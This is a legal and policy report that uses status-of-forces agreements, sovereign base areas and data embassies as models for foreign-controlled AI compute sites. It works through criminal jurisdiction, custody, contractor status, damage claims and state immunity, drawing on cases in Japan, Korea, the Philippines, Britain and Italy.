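# Status-of-forces agreements and sovereign base areas as legal models for foreign-controlled compute sites

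## What is a foreign-controlled compute site, and what legal forms could it take?

A foreign-controlled compute site is a facility for training or running advanced AI models that is located in one state while another state, or a coalition of states, directs its operation. The idea is new, but governments have long dealt with a similar problem at military bases abroad, where one state wants secure control of a place under another state's law.

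Most foreign bases operate under a status-of-forces agreement (SOFA), a treaty or executive agreement that sets the legal position of one state's forces in another. The United States stations troops in more than 70 countries. In nearly all of them, according to PolicyRisk's *Status of Forces Agreements (SOFAs)*, a SOFA determines who can arrest and prosecute those troops, whether they pay local taxes and what happens when they cause damage. The land remains the host state's territory. In Cyprus, by contrast, Britain kept two sovereign base areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, as British territory when the island became independent in 1960.

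### What the site holds and what its controller needs

An AI chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards make up a server, and racks of servers make up a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a data center as the facility that hosts clusters and their supporting infrastructure. These facilities can be large. Together AI, an American startup, has agreed to take 250 megawatts of electricity and 120,000 chips at one Saudi site, according to Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and most of the capital goes into the computing equipment.

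The site also holds intangible assets: software, training data and model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The list below sets out what the controller of such a site would need from the law. It is an inference from what the site contains and how it can fail.

1. No seizure of chips or weights. A court can order the return of seized chips, but nobody can reliably take back a copied set of weights, so even a short and lawful search could do permanent damage. A host may not need to search at all. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points to lawful-access powers, which let governments compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. Close allies may have such powers too.
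2. Control over who enters. This is already a term of some deals. Kody McKinley, in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), describes an American chip licence for a Microsoft-run site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that restricts access by staff from embargoed countries.
3. Staff who can work. Foreign engineers need visas and work permits, and probably some protection against arrest as a form of pressure. A host that refuses visas can slowly stop a site without touching it.
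4. Inspectors who can inspect. If the site operates under an agreement that limits AI, outsiders have to check it. The low-technology method that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe is for inspectors to visit, count the chips and install cameras. They need a right of entry that binds both the host and the controller.
5. Power that stays on. The loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. A host whose police may not pass the gate can still disconnect the grid outside it. At full capacity a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, on the estimate of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a short interruption is enough to hurt.
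6. The right to leave with the equipment. Most of the capital is in machines that a lorry can carry, which makes exit more realistic than it would be for a refinery. But customs officers can hold the lorry, and the buildings and substations stay behind. Brookings warns that high relocation costs could give host states leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

### Why anyone is discussing such sites

One reason comes from arms control proposals. Some people who fear artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) want states to gather their AI chips in places where inspectors can monitor them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for this purpose, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international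 law.

Article V of the draft, on "chip consolidation", applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each party must ensure that all such clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities that it has declared to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, and that the agency can monitor them. By the same deadline, each party must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within a country, requires 14 days' notice. Inspectors must have physical access, and the agency can tell a party to consolidate further if there are too many sites to monitor.

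Article V contains little about whose soil the facilities stand on or whose law governs them beyond the words "within their jurisdiction". According to the drafters' notes at If Anyone Builds It, governments need not own the chips. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned, while the owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. The drafters also chose not to require that sites be away from cities.

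Article V does not require foreign-controlled sites, since a state can comply using only sites in its own territory. If a company from one party runs a cluster in another party's territory, both states may have a claim to jurisdiction, and Article V does not specify which of them must declare the cluster. Article X is more definite about challenge inspections of suspected sites, requiring the nation "in which the site is present" to grant access within 24 hours. That nation would be the host at an ordinary foreign base but presumably the foreign controller in a sovereign area, so the site's legal form would determine which state must grant access.

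The draft seems to need at least one special site. One check that Article VII permits is rerunning a party's declared computing work at an agency facility, which has to be on some state's territory. Scher and Thiergart say this method needs a "mutually trusted data center", one that every party believes will not leak its secrets, and call this "a tall order". Neither the United States nor China seems likely to trust such a facility if the other's police and courts have their usual powers over it.

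The other reason is commercial, and here construction is already under way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries and found that the time a project takes to get running matters more than any other external cost they considered. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, against $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. They put the typical time from approval to running chips at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. (The Emirati figure leaves out the effects of the war with Iran, in which drones damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026.)

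Local opposition is part of the reason American firms would build abroad, even though the United States is nearly the fastest place to build. Some American counties have moratoriums on new data centers, and the Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* links Together AI's deal with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to that opposition. Gulf states also bring capital and cheap energy. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is to build a ten-square-mile campus that American firms will run, according to Fast Company Middle East's *UAE to build largest AI infrastructure facility outside the US*.

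Foreign operation of data centers is already common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 18% had American operators, or 48% when weighted by investment. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, include planned projects, and don't identify the operator for 36% of the investment value. Operation by a foreign company also differs from control by a foreign government. How far a government can direct a site through the company that runs it depends on jurisdiction.

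### Territory, jurisdiction and immunity

A state's territory is its land and the waters and airspace that go with it. The ground under a data center in Abu Dhabi is Emirati territory, whoever owns the servers. Sovereignty traditionally means a state's supreme authority within its territory, so the UAE can decide whether to admit foreign troops or foreign data centers.

Jurisdiction is the legal power to govern particular people, things or conduct, and lawyers divide it into three:

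- Jurisdiction to make law. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to give the government data even when the data sit abroad.
- Jurisdiction to judge. A court in California hears a claim against a Californian cloud company over something it did in Abu Dhabi.
- Jurisdiction to enforce. Police officers open the door of the data center and carry out a server.

A state can fairly easily make laws and judge cases that reach beyond its borders. It can regulate conduct on its own soil (the territorial principle) and its own citizens and companies elsewhere (the nationality principle). Enforcement mostly stops at the border. American officers may not seize a server in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's consent, but an American court can fine the company at home until it hands over the server's contents. Richardson and colleagues therefore distinguish claiming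 jurisdiction from having control. Whether a claim has any effect depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the states concerned.

Two kinds of protection limit what the host can do on its own soil. Immunity shields a person, a state or an object from another state's courts or enforcement officers. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, for example, treats diplomatic couriers as completely immune from civil and criminal jurisdiction while they travel through a foreign country. Inviolability bars entry, search and seizure without consent, and the standard example is an embassy building with its archives. Neither suspends the host's law. A diplomat must still obey the speed limit, but the local court can't try the diplomat for speeding unless the diplomat's own government waives the immunity.

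A state does not gain territory by running an embassy or a military base abroad, though many people believe it does. A federal appeals court in Washington addressed this belief in 2017, in *Kathey-Lee Galvin and Blaise Pellegrin v. United States of America*. Galvin, an American political officer, was severely injured when the 2010 earthquake in Haiti destroyed her embassy housing. She and her husband sued the US government for negligence under a statute that excludes claims "arising in a foreign country", and argued that embassy housing was not really a foreign country. The court disagreed, because under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations an embassy remains the host's territory, even though host officials generally cannot enter it without permission.

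The judges treated bases the same way, citing a 1949 Supreme Court decision about an American base in Newfoundland held on a 99-year lease. That decision is narrower authority because it interprets "foreign country" in one American statute, but it shows that even a very long lease need not make the land American. Some professionals still mistake such sites for the foreign state's territory. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, a law firm's note on a Saudi bill for foreign-law data centers, describes the centers as part of the originating country's territory, "like traditional embassies".

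### From commercial site to sovereign area

The possible forms for a compute site range from almost no foreign legal control to nearly complete control. The land belongs to the controller only in the last row.

| Form | Whose territory | What the foreign controller holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary commercial site | Host's | Property and contract rights under the host's law | Most data centers that foreign companies run |
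| Site with immunities | Host's | Protection of named premises, data or staff from the host's courts and officers | Estonia's data center in Luxembourg |
| SOFA base | Host's | Use of the site by consent, and a share of jurisdiction over its own personnel | American bases in Germany |
| Long lease with full jurisdiction | Host's, in title | Power to make, judge and enforce law on the land | Guantánamo Bay in Cuba |
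| Sovereign area | Controller's | All the powers of a state, less whatever it has promised not to do | Akrotiri and Dhekelia |

These forms are ranked by control over the site, and a higher rank does not always mean better protection for the machines. A SOFA mostly covers people, such as who may try a soldier and who needs a visa. An agreement that makes a server room inviolable might protect model weights better than a SOFA would, although it ranks lower.

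Governments are currently arguing over whether a commercial site should also have immunities. At New Clark City in the Philippines, the United States is backing a 4,000-acre hub for AI and related industries. After media reports that American staff would have diplomatic immunity there, the head of the Philippine agency that manages the land said, "That's their request but we did not agree to that", and described the arrangement as a normal commercial agreement, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reports that the two governments still had not settled the terms in late November 2026, and that Philippine trade officials were aiming for a legal framework by the end of the year.

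A data embassy is a set of servers in one state that a treaty or law places under the protection, and partly the law, of another. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. The name is somewhat misleading, because diplomatic inviolability covers buildings that a state uses for diplomatic purposes. A hall full of servers training a model is not obviously such a building, so its protection has to come from a separate agreement. *Data embassies*, a sceptical essay, calls the idea "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". Abu Dhabi's G42 is nonetheless offering to store other countries' data in its facilities under those countries' own laws, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

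Searches of the web, preprints and news in December 2026 found no author who recommends a SOFA or a sovereign area for an AI computing site. Two publications come close. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* extends the data embassy from stored records to live systems and, in some cases, to compute and AI infrastructure, but its purpose is to keep a government's own services running in a crisis. McKinley, in War on the Rocks, calls data centers "the new military bases", but he stresses that the Gulf deals "are not treaties" and wants tighter contracts that require weights to be locked to particular hardware, chips to be tracked, and computing quotas to be cut automatically after a violation. Any account of how a SOFA or a sovereign area would work for a compute site is therefore an inference from how those arrangements have worked for soldiers.

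## Who prosecutes a crime under a status-of-forces agreement?

The rules on crime are the best-tested part of a SOFA because troops have committed crimes near foreign bases for as long as the bases have existed. Many agreements take these rules, in places word for word, from Article VII of the NATO SOFA, which the allies signed in London on 19 June 1951. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces* (1955) contains the full text.

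Under Article VII, foreign soldiers can be tried for most crimes by either the host state or their own. The difficulty is deciding which state has the first right to try a case.

### How Article VII divides the cases

The article applies to three groups, which Article I defines. The force is the personnel of the sending state's army, navy or air force who are in the host state on official duties. The civilian component is the civilians who accompany the force and work for one of its armed services. Dependants are the spouses of people in the first two groups, and those people's children who depend on them for support.

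The civilian component also excludes stateless people, citizens of countries outside NATO, and anyone who is a citizen of the host country or ordinarily lives there. An Indian engineer employed by the US Air Force in Germany would therefore fall outside it.

For someone inside these groups, the analysis runs in this order:

1. Is the act a crime under both states' laws? If only one state punishes it, that state has exclusive jurisdiction. A soldier who disobeys an order has usually broken only the sending state's law. The sending state's exclusive jurisdiction covers only people who are subject to its military law.
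2. If both states punish the act, jurisdiction is concurrent, and the sending state has the primary right in two situations. One is an offence "solely against the property or security" of that state, or solely against another member of the force or civilian component, or a dependant. The other is an offence arising from an act or omission "done in the performance of official duty".
3. In every other concurrent case the host has the primary right. A soldier who robs a local shop goes to the local court.
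4. Either state may waive its primary right. If the other state asks for a waiver because the case is particularly important to it, the state with the right must give the request "sympathetic consideration". It may still refuse.
5. After an acquittal, or a conviction and sentence, the other state may not try the person again for the same offence in the same territory.

This sequence is the same whether the crime took place on or off base. Under the Japanese agreement, for example, Japan has the first right to try an off-duty American soldier who assaults a Japanese cleaner inside the gate. The Associated Press' *Japan, U.S. to sign pact to limit base workers' immunity* (2016) describes Americans in Japan as immune for crimes "while on duty or on base", but the agreement has no exception for crimes on base.

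Custody is separate from jurisdiction. If the host is going to try a suspect whom the sending state already holds, the sending state keeps custody until the host brings a charge. The host's police and prosecutors dislike this rule because they have to build a case while the suspect is on a foreign base.

### Who decides that an act was on duty

The NATO text does not specify who decides whether an act was part of official duty, or what happens if the host disagrees. Britain filled this gap in its Visiting Forces Act 1952, which makes a certificate from the sending state sufficient evidence that the act was part of official duty unless someone proves otherwise.

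Three American agreements in Asia follow the structure of Article VII but settle the points it leaves open in different ways. The table draws on the texts that the United Nations (1960) published for Japan, on the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Under Article IV of the Mutual Defense Treaty* (1966) for South Korea, on the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Treatment of United States Armed Forces Visiting the Philippines* (1998), and on later changes.

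| | NATO (1951) | Japan (1960) | South Korea (1966) | Philippines (1998) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of official duty | No rule | Commander's certificate, unless the contrary is proved in court | American certificate; Korea can object only through talks | Commander's certificate; Manila can ask for a review |
| Host's answer to a waiver request | Sympathetic consideration | Sympathetic consideration | Originally yes, unless the case is of particular importance; case by case since 1991 | Yes, unless the case is of particular importance |
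| How long the sending state keeps a suspect the host will try | Until charge | Until indictment, or earlier for murder or rape if Washington agrees | Until proceedings end, but only until indictment for listed serious crimes | Until proceedings end, with a one-year limit |

Whoever issues the certificate can move a case from one country's courts to another's. In South Korea, a general or admiral signs it after taking legal advice. Korean prosecutors can question it, first with a military lawyer and then in discussions between the Ministry of Justice and the American command, but it stands unless the two sides agree to change it, according to United States Forces Korea's *Criminal Jurisdiction Under Article XXII, Status of Forces Agreement* (2021). In Japan, a judge can reject the certificate on the evidence.

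The Korean agreement limits what a certificate can cover. Under United States Forces Korea's *Agreed Minutes to the Agreement Under Article IV*, official duty includes only acts that a person's duties require, not everything the person does while on duty. That covers a driver moving a vehicle in a convoy, but presumably not a guard who beats up a visitor during a shift.

Japan's stronger legal position has made little practical difference. Between 2014 and 2023, Japanese prosecutors dropped the cases of 787 American troops and civilian employees because the offences had occurred on duty. A Justice Ministry official gave this figure in parliament and said Japan had never claimed jurisdiction in such a case, according to Japan Press Weekly's *None of US soldiers who committed crimes in Japan 'while on duty'* (2023). The outlet is close to the Communist Party, whose member questioned the official,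 but the figure is the ministry's own.

Practice also differs from the text on waivers. In October 1953 a Japanese official, Minoru Tsuda, stated that Japan would not normally use its primary right to prosecute except in cases of material importance to it. The American government regards this as a unilateral statement of policy rather than an agreement, according to a record published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. South Korea ended automatic waivers in 1991, as Deseret News' *S. Korea gets some authority over U.S. troops* reported at the time, and now has to decide each case individually. The Americans must request a waiver within 21 days of learning of the offence, and Korea then has 28 days to answer, usually with up to 14 more if it asks for them. If Korea misses the deadline, the American military may try the case itself.

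The Korean rules also apply mostly in peacetime. If hostilities break out under the mutual defence treaty, the criminal jurisdiction provisions stop applying at once and the United States has exclusive jurisdiction over its people. The same happens wherever Korea declares martial law. Under the 1966 wording, that clause would have applied during the few hours of martial law in December 2024. Japan and the United States can each suspend the criminal jurisdiction provisions of their agreement during hostilities, but only with 60 days' notice.

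### Civilians and contractors

Article VII assigns the sending state's rights to its "military authorities", but in 1957 the US Supreme Court limited the military's power to try American civilians. Courts-martial had convicted Clarice Covert of murdering her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and Dorothy Smith of murdering hers, an Army officer, in Japan. In *Reid v. Covert* the court held that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime, because the Constitution entitled them to a civilian court and a jury. In 1960 it extended the rule to lesser crimes and to civilian employees.

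The SOFAs still gave the American military the primary right to prosecute some civilians, but the military no longer had a court that could try them. Ordinary federal criminal law mostly did not apply abroad, so if the host country chose not to prosecute a civilian, often nobody could.

Congress narrowed this gap with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000. The act lets a civilian federal court try someone who worked for or accompanied the armed forces abroad, if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison had it occurred on US federal land. It covers the Defense Department's civilian employees, its contractors and their employees, and dependants, but not citizens of the host country or people who ordinarily live there. Since 2004 it has also covered other agencies' staff and contractors if their work supports the Defense Department's mission abroad. If the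 host has prosecuted the person or is doing so, an American prosecution needs approval from the Justice Department's top officials.

The act changed American law but not the treaties, so a host country that holds an American civilian does not have to send the suspect home for trial. In 2021 the American command in Korea was still telling its lawyers that it had "no effective criminal jurisdiction over civilians in peacetime", and that they should normally request waivers only for soldiers. The command also does not normally issue duty certificates for civilians. Instead, it sends the Korean prosecutor a statement that the conduct took place on duty and asks the prosecutor to consider it.

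Company employees usually have even less protection, because the NATO definition covers only people whom an armed service employs. Some recent agreements explicitly exclude contractors. Japan's access agreements with Britain (UK government, 2023) and the Philippines (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) do so in their definitions of the civilian component. The American defence agreement with the Philippines (Supreme Court of the Philippines, *Enhanced Defense Cooperation*, 2014) lets contractors into the bases that American forces use but excludes them from "United States personnel", and it applies that exclusion to the 1998 agreement too.

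The agreements with Japan and South Korea create an intermediate status for contractors whom the American government designates after consulting the host. It may designate them only where open bidding is impractical, for example because of security or the technical qualifications required, which would describe an AI cluster fairly well. Designated contractors get easier entry and exemptions from some taxes and customs duties. Japan and South Korea keep the primary right to prosecute them, although South Korea's agreement gives them the same custody rules and fair-trial guarantees as soldiers.

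Japan is the one significant exception, because the civilian component there has included some contractor employees. In 2016 the Associated Press counted 7,000 Americans working as civilian contractors at bases in Japan. That year a former marine who worked for a contractor at Kadena Air Base raped and killed a 20-year-old woman in Okinawa. Japan could try him whatever his legal status, because he was off duty, and a court in Naha sentenced him to life in prison. His status still caused such anger that in January 2017 the two governments signed a supplementary agreement to limit and clarify who belongs to the civilian component, as Wikipedia's *U.S.–Japan Status of Forces Agreement* recounts. Contractor employees can still qualify if their work is essential to the American mission and needs a high degree of skill.

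### What the test cases changed

On 30 January 1957, US Army Specialist William Girard was guarding a machine gun at a firing range in Gunma, Japan. He used a grenade launcher to fire an empty cartridge case at Naka Sakai, a Japanese woman who was collecting scrap metal, and killed her. His commander certified that he had acted on duty. Japan said it had proof that he had not, and the two governments' joint committee could not agree. The United States then waived whatever right it had to try him. Girard sued to stop the handover, and in July the US Supreme Court ruled against him. In November a Japanese court convicted him of causing death by bodily injury and gave him a suspended three-year sentence.

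The case left the treaty text alone. It did establish that the American government may constitutionally hand a soldier to a foreign court, even after certifying that he was on duty. (It also sits awkwardly with the Justice Ministry's "Never", unless the official was counting only from the 1960 agreement.)

On 4 September 1995, two US marines and a US sailor abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl in Okinawa. Japan had the primary right to prosecute, but the United States already held the men, and the agreement let it keep them until they were indicted on 29 September. Until then, Japanese police had to question suspects who lived on a base. In March 1996, the Naha District Court sentenced the men to between six and a half and seven years in prison.

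On 25 October 1995 the two governments' joint committee agreed, without amending the agreement, that the United States would give sympathetic consideration to requests for custody before indictment in murder or rape cases. In return, a follow-up, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Committee Agreement on Measures to Strengthen Investigative Cooperation*, allows an American representative to sit in on the interrogation if the Americans ask. The United States can still refuse to hand a suspect over early.

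South Korea won a firmer version of the same change. Its 1966 agreement let US forces keep suspects in custody until all appeals were over. A revision announced in December 2000 moved the handover to the time of indictment for major crimes, and let Korean police keep suspects they had arrested themselves for an egregious murder or rape (USINFO, 2000). In 2012 the two sides agreed to allow Korean custody before indictment (The Korea Times, 2012). Kulish (2014) notes in *Legal Dilemmas and Elections* that the 2000 revision, which took effect in 2001, changed only custody, not jurisdiction.

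**The two schoolgirls, South Korea, 2002.** On 13 June 2002 an American armoured vehicle on a training exercise crushed two schoolgirls, Shin Hyo-sun and Shim Mi-seon, on a narrow road north of Seoul. The American military charged the driver and the vehicle's commander, both sergeants, with negligent homicide. Because the men were on duty, the United States had the primary right to prosecute them, and it refused a Korean request to waive that right. In November American courts-martial acquitted both men, and the rule against second trials prevented Korea from trying them again. Huge candlelight protests followed, and President Bush apologised. A safety agreement in 2003 required escorts and advance notice when armoured vehicles use public roads, but the rule on official duty did not change.

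The 1998 Visiting Forces Agreement, made after the permanent American bases in the Philippines had closed, applied in both the Smith and Pemberton cases. In December 2006, a court in Makati convicted Lance Corporal Daniel Smith of raping a Filipina at Subic Bay in November 2005. It acquitted three other marines and sent Smith to a local jail. Before the end of the month, officials moved him to the US embassy compound under the Romulo-Kenney Agreement, a deal between the Philippine foreign secretary and the American ambassador. Lawyerly quotes that agreement from the later litigation.

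In February 2009 the Philippine Supreme Court upheld the Visiting Forces Agreement but rejected the deal that had placed Smith in American custody after his conviction. The court reasoned that American custody "until completion of all judicial proceedings" applied before conviction, while a convicted person had to serve the sentence in an agreed facility under Philippine authorities. Smith never went back to a Philippine jail, because the Court of Appeals acquitted him that April, some weeks after the complainant cast doubt on her own account.

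The ruling did shape the next case. On 11 October 2014 Lance Corporal Joseph Scott Pemberton killed Jennifer Laude, a transgender woman, in Olongapo. Prosecutors charged him with murder. On 1 December 2015 a court convicted him of the lesser crime of homicide and sentenced him to six to twelve years, which it later shortened. The verdict came two weeks short of a year after the charge. The agreement frees the United States from its custody obligations if Philippine proceedings, not counting appeals, take longer than a year. Pemberton served his time at the Philippine military headquarters, with American guards inside. In September 2020 President Duterte, who had given notice earlier that year to end the Visiting Forces Agreement, pardoned him.

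**Harry Dunn, England, 2019.** The immunity in this case was diplomatic, although it is often described as a SOFA case. On 27 August 2019, Anne Sacoolas was driving on the wrong side of the road near RAF Croughton, an American communications station in Northamptonshire, when she hit and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. Her husband worked at the station. Under a 1995 exchange of notes, Britain treated such staff as part of the US embassy, and in return the United States waived the staff's criminal immunity for acts outside their duties. The waiver did not mention families. The High Court confirmed in 2020 that Sacoolas therefore had an immunity that her husband lacked. She had flown home within three weeks of the crash.

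British prosecutors charged her with causing death by dangerous driving, and in January 2020 the United States refused to extradite her. In October 2022 she pleaded guilty by video link to causing death by careless driving, and in December a judge gave her an eight-month suspended sentence. The two governments had extended the waiver to families in July 2020. If the NATO rules had governed the case, Britain would have had the first right to try her, because Article VII gives the sending state no primary right over dependants. The Korean agreement does give the United States that right. Croughton is also more like a compute site than a barracks is, because it is a technical station with civilian staff for which the two governments found ordinary SOFA status inadequate.

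In these cases, public anger led to earlier transfers of custody, a broader waiver and a shorter list of protected people. The United States has conceded far less over crimes committed on official duty. Its main concession is a 2011 framework for civilian employees in Japan, adopted after one caused a fatal traffic accident on duty. If the United States does not prosecute a serious on-duty crime by such an employee, it will give "favorable consideration" to letting Japan do so, according to Ryukyu Shimpo's *Japan has jurisdiction over the fatal traffic accident* (2011).

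### An engineer copies the weights

Suppose the United States runs a compute site on a base in a NATO country in peacetime. An American engineer copies a model's weights to a private drive and takes the drive off the base. Host law and American law both punish this. No SOFA mentions model weights, so the answers below are inferences from the agreements' texts.

If the engineer is a soldier, the United States has the first right to prosecute and can hold a court-martial. Its stronger ground is that the theft was an offence solely against American property or security, since Article VII counts breaking a law on official secrets as a security offence. Official duty is a weaker ground because the soldier's job gave access to the weights but did not require stealing them, and under the narrow Korean definition the theft would not count as official duty.

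But the word "solely" could cause trouble at a compute site. A private company may own the weights, a coalition may own them jointly, or the host may have contributed secret data. The theft then harms someone besides the American state, and the host has the primary right unless the United States can present the theft as purely a breach of its own security.

A government civilian's status depends first on the employer. An engineer who works for the Air Force belongs to the civilian component, so on paper the United States has the same primary right to prosecute the engineer as it has to prosecute a soldier. But it cannot hold a court-martial and would have to bring the engineer home for trial in a federal court. The host could object that Article VII gives the primary right to military authorities, not to the Justice Department. An engineer from the Department of Energy or the Department of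 Commerce is probably outside the civilian component, because neither department is an armed service. A civilian agency might well run such a site, and its staff would then need a separate agreement or diplomatic status for any protection from the host's courts.

The host has jurisdiction over a company employee, as it does over any other foreigner who commits a crime there. The United States could bring its own charges, under the 2000 act if the company had a Defense Department contract, or under the federal law on trade secrets, which reaches American citizens abroad. It would still need the host to extradite the engineer. American military police could not make the arrest off base. Jiji Press' *U.S. Military Police Detain Civilian in Okinawa by Mistake* (2025) reported that a patrol detained an American civilian off base in November 2025, and that the two governments had to acknowledge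 a mistake because the agreement does not allow such detentions.

A trial in the host's courts also puts the weights at risk again. Investigators will want the drive and the server logs, and Article VII obliges both states to help each other collect evidence, including by seizing objects and, in proper cases, handing them over. The state that hands over a drive may require its return, but someone could copy it first. The Japanese agreement protects a site better. Japanese police normally need American consent to search inside an American base or to search the American forces' property anywhere in Japan, and the Americans carry out the search themselves on request. That protection would not cover an engineer's own drive in a flat in town.

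The worst case for the controller is that the engineer copied the weights for the host's own intelligence service. The controller could still court-martial a soldier, but if the engineer were a company employee, the only prosecutors who could act locally would work for the government that received the weights. A controller could reduce this risk by letting only soldiers handle the weights, or by having the agreement cover the engineers by name or job. South Korea has accepted something close to the second option for workers from third countries, who count as part of the civilian component if they work only for the American forces and have skills that neither American nor Korean sources can supply.

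## What civil claims, taxes, entry rights and say over use does the host keep?

Most problems at a base, such as fuel leaks, unpaid overtime and jet noise, are not crimes. Article II of the NATO SOFA requires the force, its civilians and their dependants to respect the host's law and stay out of its politics, but sets no penalty. What the host can do about a breach depends on the subject. It also depends on other treaties, because the governments concerned set the conditions for sending forces in "separate arrangements".

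### Who pays for damage

Article VIII, in the UK Foreign Office's published text, sorts claims by who suffered the loss and whether the person who caused it was on duty. The allies waive most claims against each other for damage to military property and for injuries to their own troops on duty. If a force damages other government property, such as a public library, a single arbitrator decides liability and the amount. The arbitrator must be a citizen of the host state who holds or has held high judicial office.

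Private victims claim from the host government if a member of the force caused the damage on official duty, or if the force is legally responsible for some other reason. The host applies the law that governs claims against its own army, pays in its own currency, and then recovers part of the money from the sending state.

Suppose the US Army runs a compute site on a base in the Netherlands. A soldier overfills the backup generators' diesel tank, and the fuel ruins €400,000 worth of a neighbouring grower's tomatoes.

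1. The grower files a claim with the Dutch authorities, who handle it as if the Dutch army had spilled the fuel.
2. They agree on €400,000 and pay it.
3. They send the American government the details and a proposed split. If it does not reply within two months, the treaty treats the split as accepted.
4. The Netherlands includes the claim in its next half-yearly account. The United States owes 75%, or €300,000, and the Netherlands bears the other €100,000.

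If the United States and Britain ran the site together and were both responsible, each would pay a full share of €160,000 and the Netherlands would pay half a share, €80,000. If the Netherlands were responsible too, each country would pay a third. A coalition could use this formula with little change.

The host pays part of the bill even when it is blameless, probably because it decides how much the victim gets and would have little reason to be careful if another government paid the full amount.

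The grower could also sue the soldier and might win, but nobody could enforce the judgment in the Netherlands, because Article VIII bars enforcement against individuals over their official duties. For private acts, such as crashing a car on a day off, the host assesses the damage and sends a report to the sending state, which decides whether to offer an *ex gratia* payment (one made without accepting liability). The victim can sue the soldier in a local court until they accept such a payment as full settlement, and the sending state may not claim immunity for the soldier. If the two governments disagree about whether an act was official, the arbitrator makes the final decision, whereas the criminal rules in Article VII provide no such arbitrator.

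This procedure excludes contract claims, so a compute site's unpaid electricity supplier would have to claim some other way. It also covers only damage "in the territory of the receiving State". If criminals used a model trained in the Netherlands to attack a hospital in Brazil, the hospital could not claim under Article VIII.

### The Cermis disaster

On 3 February 1998 an American Marine Corps jet on a low-level training flight in the Italian Alps cut a ski lift cable at Cermis, near Cavalese. Twenty people from six countries died, three of them Italian. Italy asked the United States to waive its first right to try the crew. General Clark, who commanded American forces in Europe, refused and confirmed that the flight was an American mission, not a NATO one, according to the Italian Chamber of Deputies. In July 1998 an Italian judge ruled that the United States had jurisdiction. In March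 1999 an American court-martial acquitted the pilot, Captain Richard Ashby, of manslaughter. The Marine Corps later dismissed him and his navigator for destroying a videotape of the flight.

The families also had trouble getting compensation. Reuters reported after the verdict that the American government had turned down the German and Belgian families, who then had to claim from Italy. According to Worldcrunch, Italy paid each victim's family $65,000 in February 1999, the US Congress rejected a bill for a $40 million compensation fund in May, and in December the Italian parliament approved $1.9 million per victim, 75% of which the treaty obliged the United States to refund.

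For twenty victims that comes to $38 million, of which the American share is $28.5 million and the Italian share $9.5 million. Congress had refused to set up a fund of almost the same size, but the United States still owed three quarters of the money once Italy had paid. So the formula protected the families from American domestic politics, though the process was still slow. The Italian vote came 22 months after the crash, and the American embassy spent two and a half years on compensation and on repairing its reputation, according to ADST's *Diplomacy After Tragedy* (2021), which draws on the recollections of a diplomat who worked there.

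### Suing the foreign state itself

Victims who want a court order rather than money would have to sue the state that runs the base, but state immunity usually stops them. Under this rule of customary international law, one state's courts may not judge another state's sovereign acts. Most courts no longer extend immunity to commercial acts, so a state that owes rent on a trade office can usually be sued like any other tenant.

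Courts have applied state immunity broadly to activities on foreign bases. In *Holland v Lampen-Wolfe* (2000), an American academic who taught at Menwith Hill, an American signals station in Yorkshire, sued the base's education officer for libel over a memo about her teaching. The House of Lords held that the United States was immune because educating its personnel was part of running the base. If immunity covers a university course, it would presumably cover training a military AI model. It probably would not cover renting spare chips to paying customers, and if a cluster did both, a judge would have to decide which use counted.

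A claimant who wins a case may also be unable to collect, because a second immunity protects a state's property from seizure unless the state uses it for commercial purposes. Even a court with jurisdiction over the claim may therefore be unable to have the servers seized.

Residents troubled by aircraft noise near Yokota Air Base, west of Tokyo, could not stop its night flights by suing either Japan or the United States. In 1993 Japan's Supreme Court held that the Japanese government could not restrict American operations at a base unless a treaty or statute gave it that power. In April 2002 the same court dismissed the residents' case against the United States, which also sought damages, because the flights were sovereign acts.

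Residents can still get damages from Japan for past noise. In 2017 a court in Okinawa awarded about ¥30 billion to some 22,000 people living around Kadena Air Base, and in 2019 an appeal court reduced the sum to about ¥26 billion. The Japanese agreement has the same 75/25 rule as NATO's, which would put the American share at about ¥19.5 billion. But the United States maintains that it owes nothing for flying that the security treaty permits, and Japan has borne the awards. The rule that worked at Cermis failed here because the two governments never agreed that it applied. Neighbours of a compute site with loud cooling fans could likewise expect money from their own government but no order to turn the fans off.

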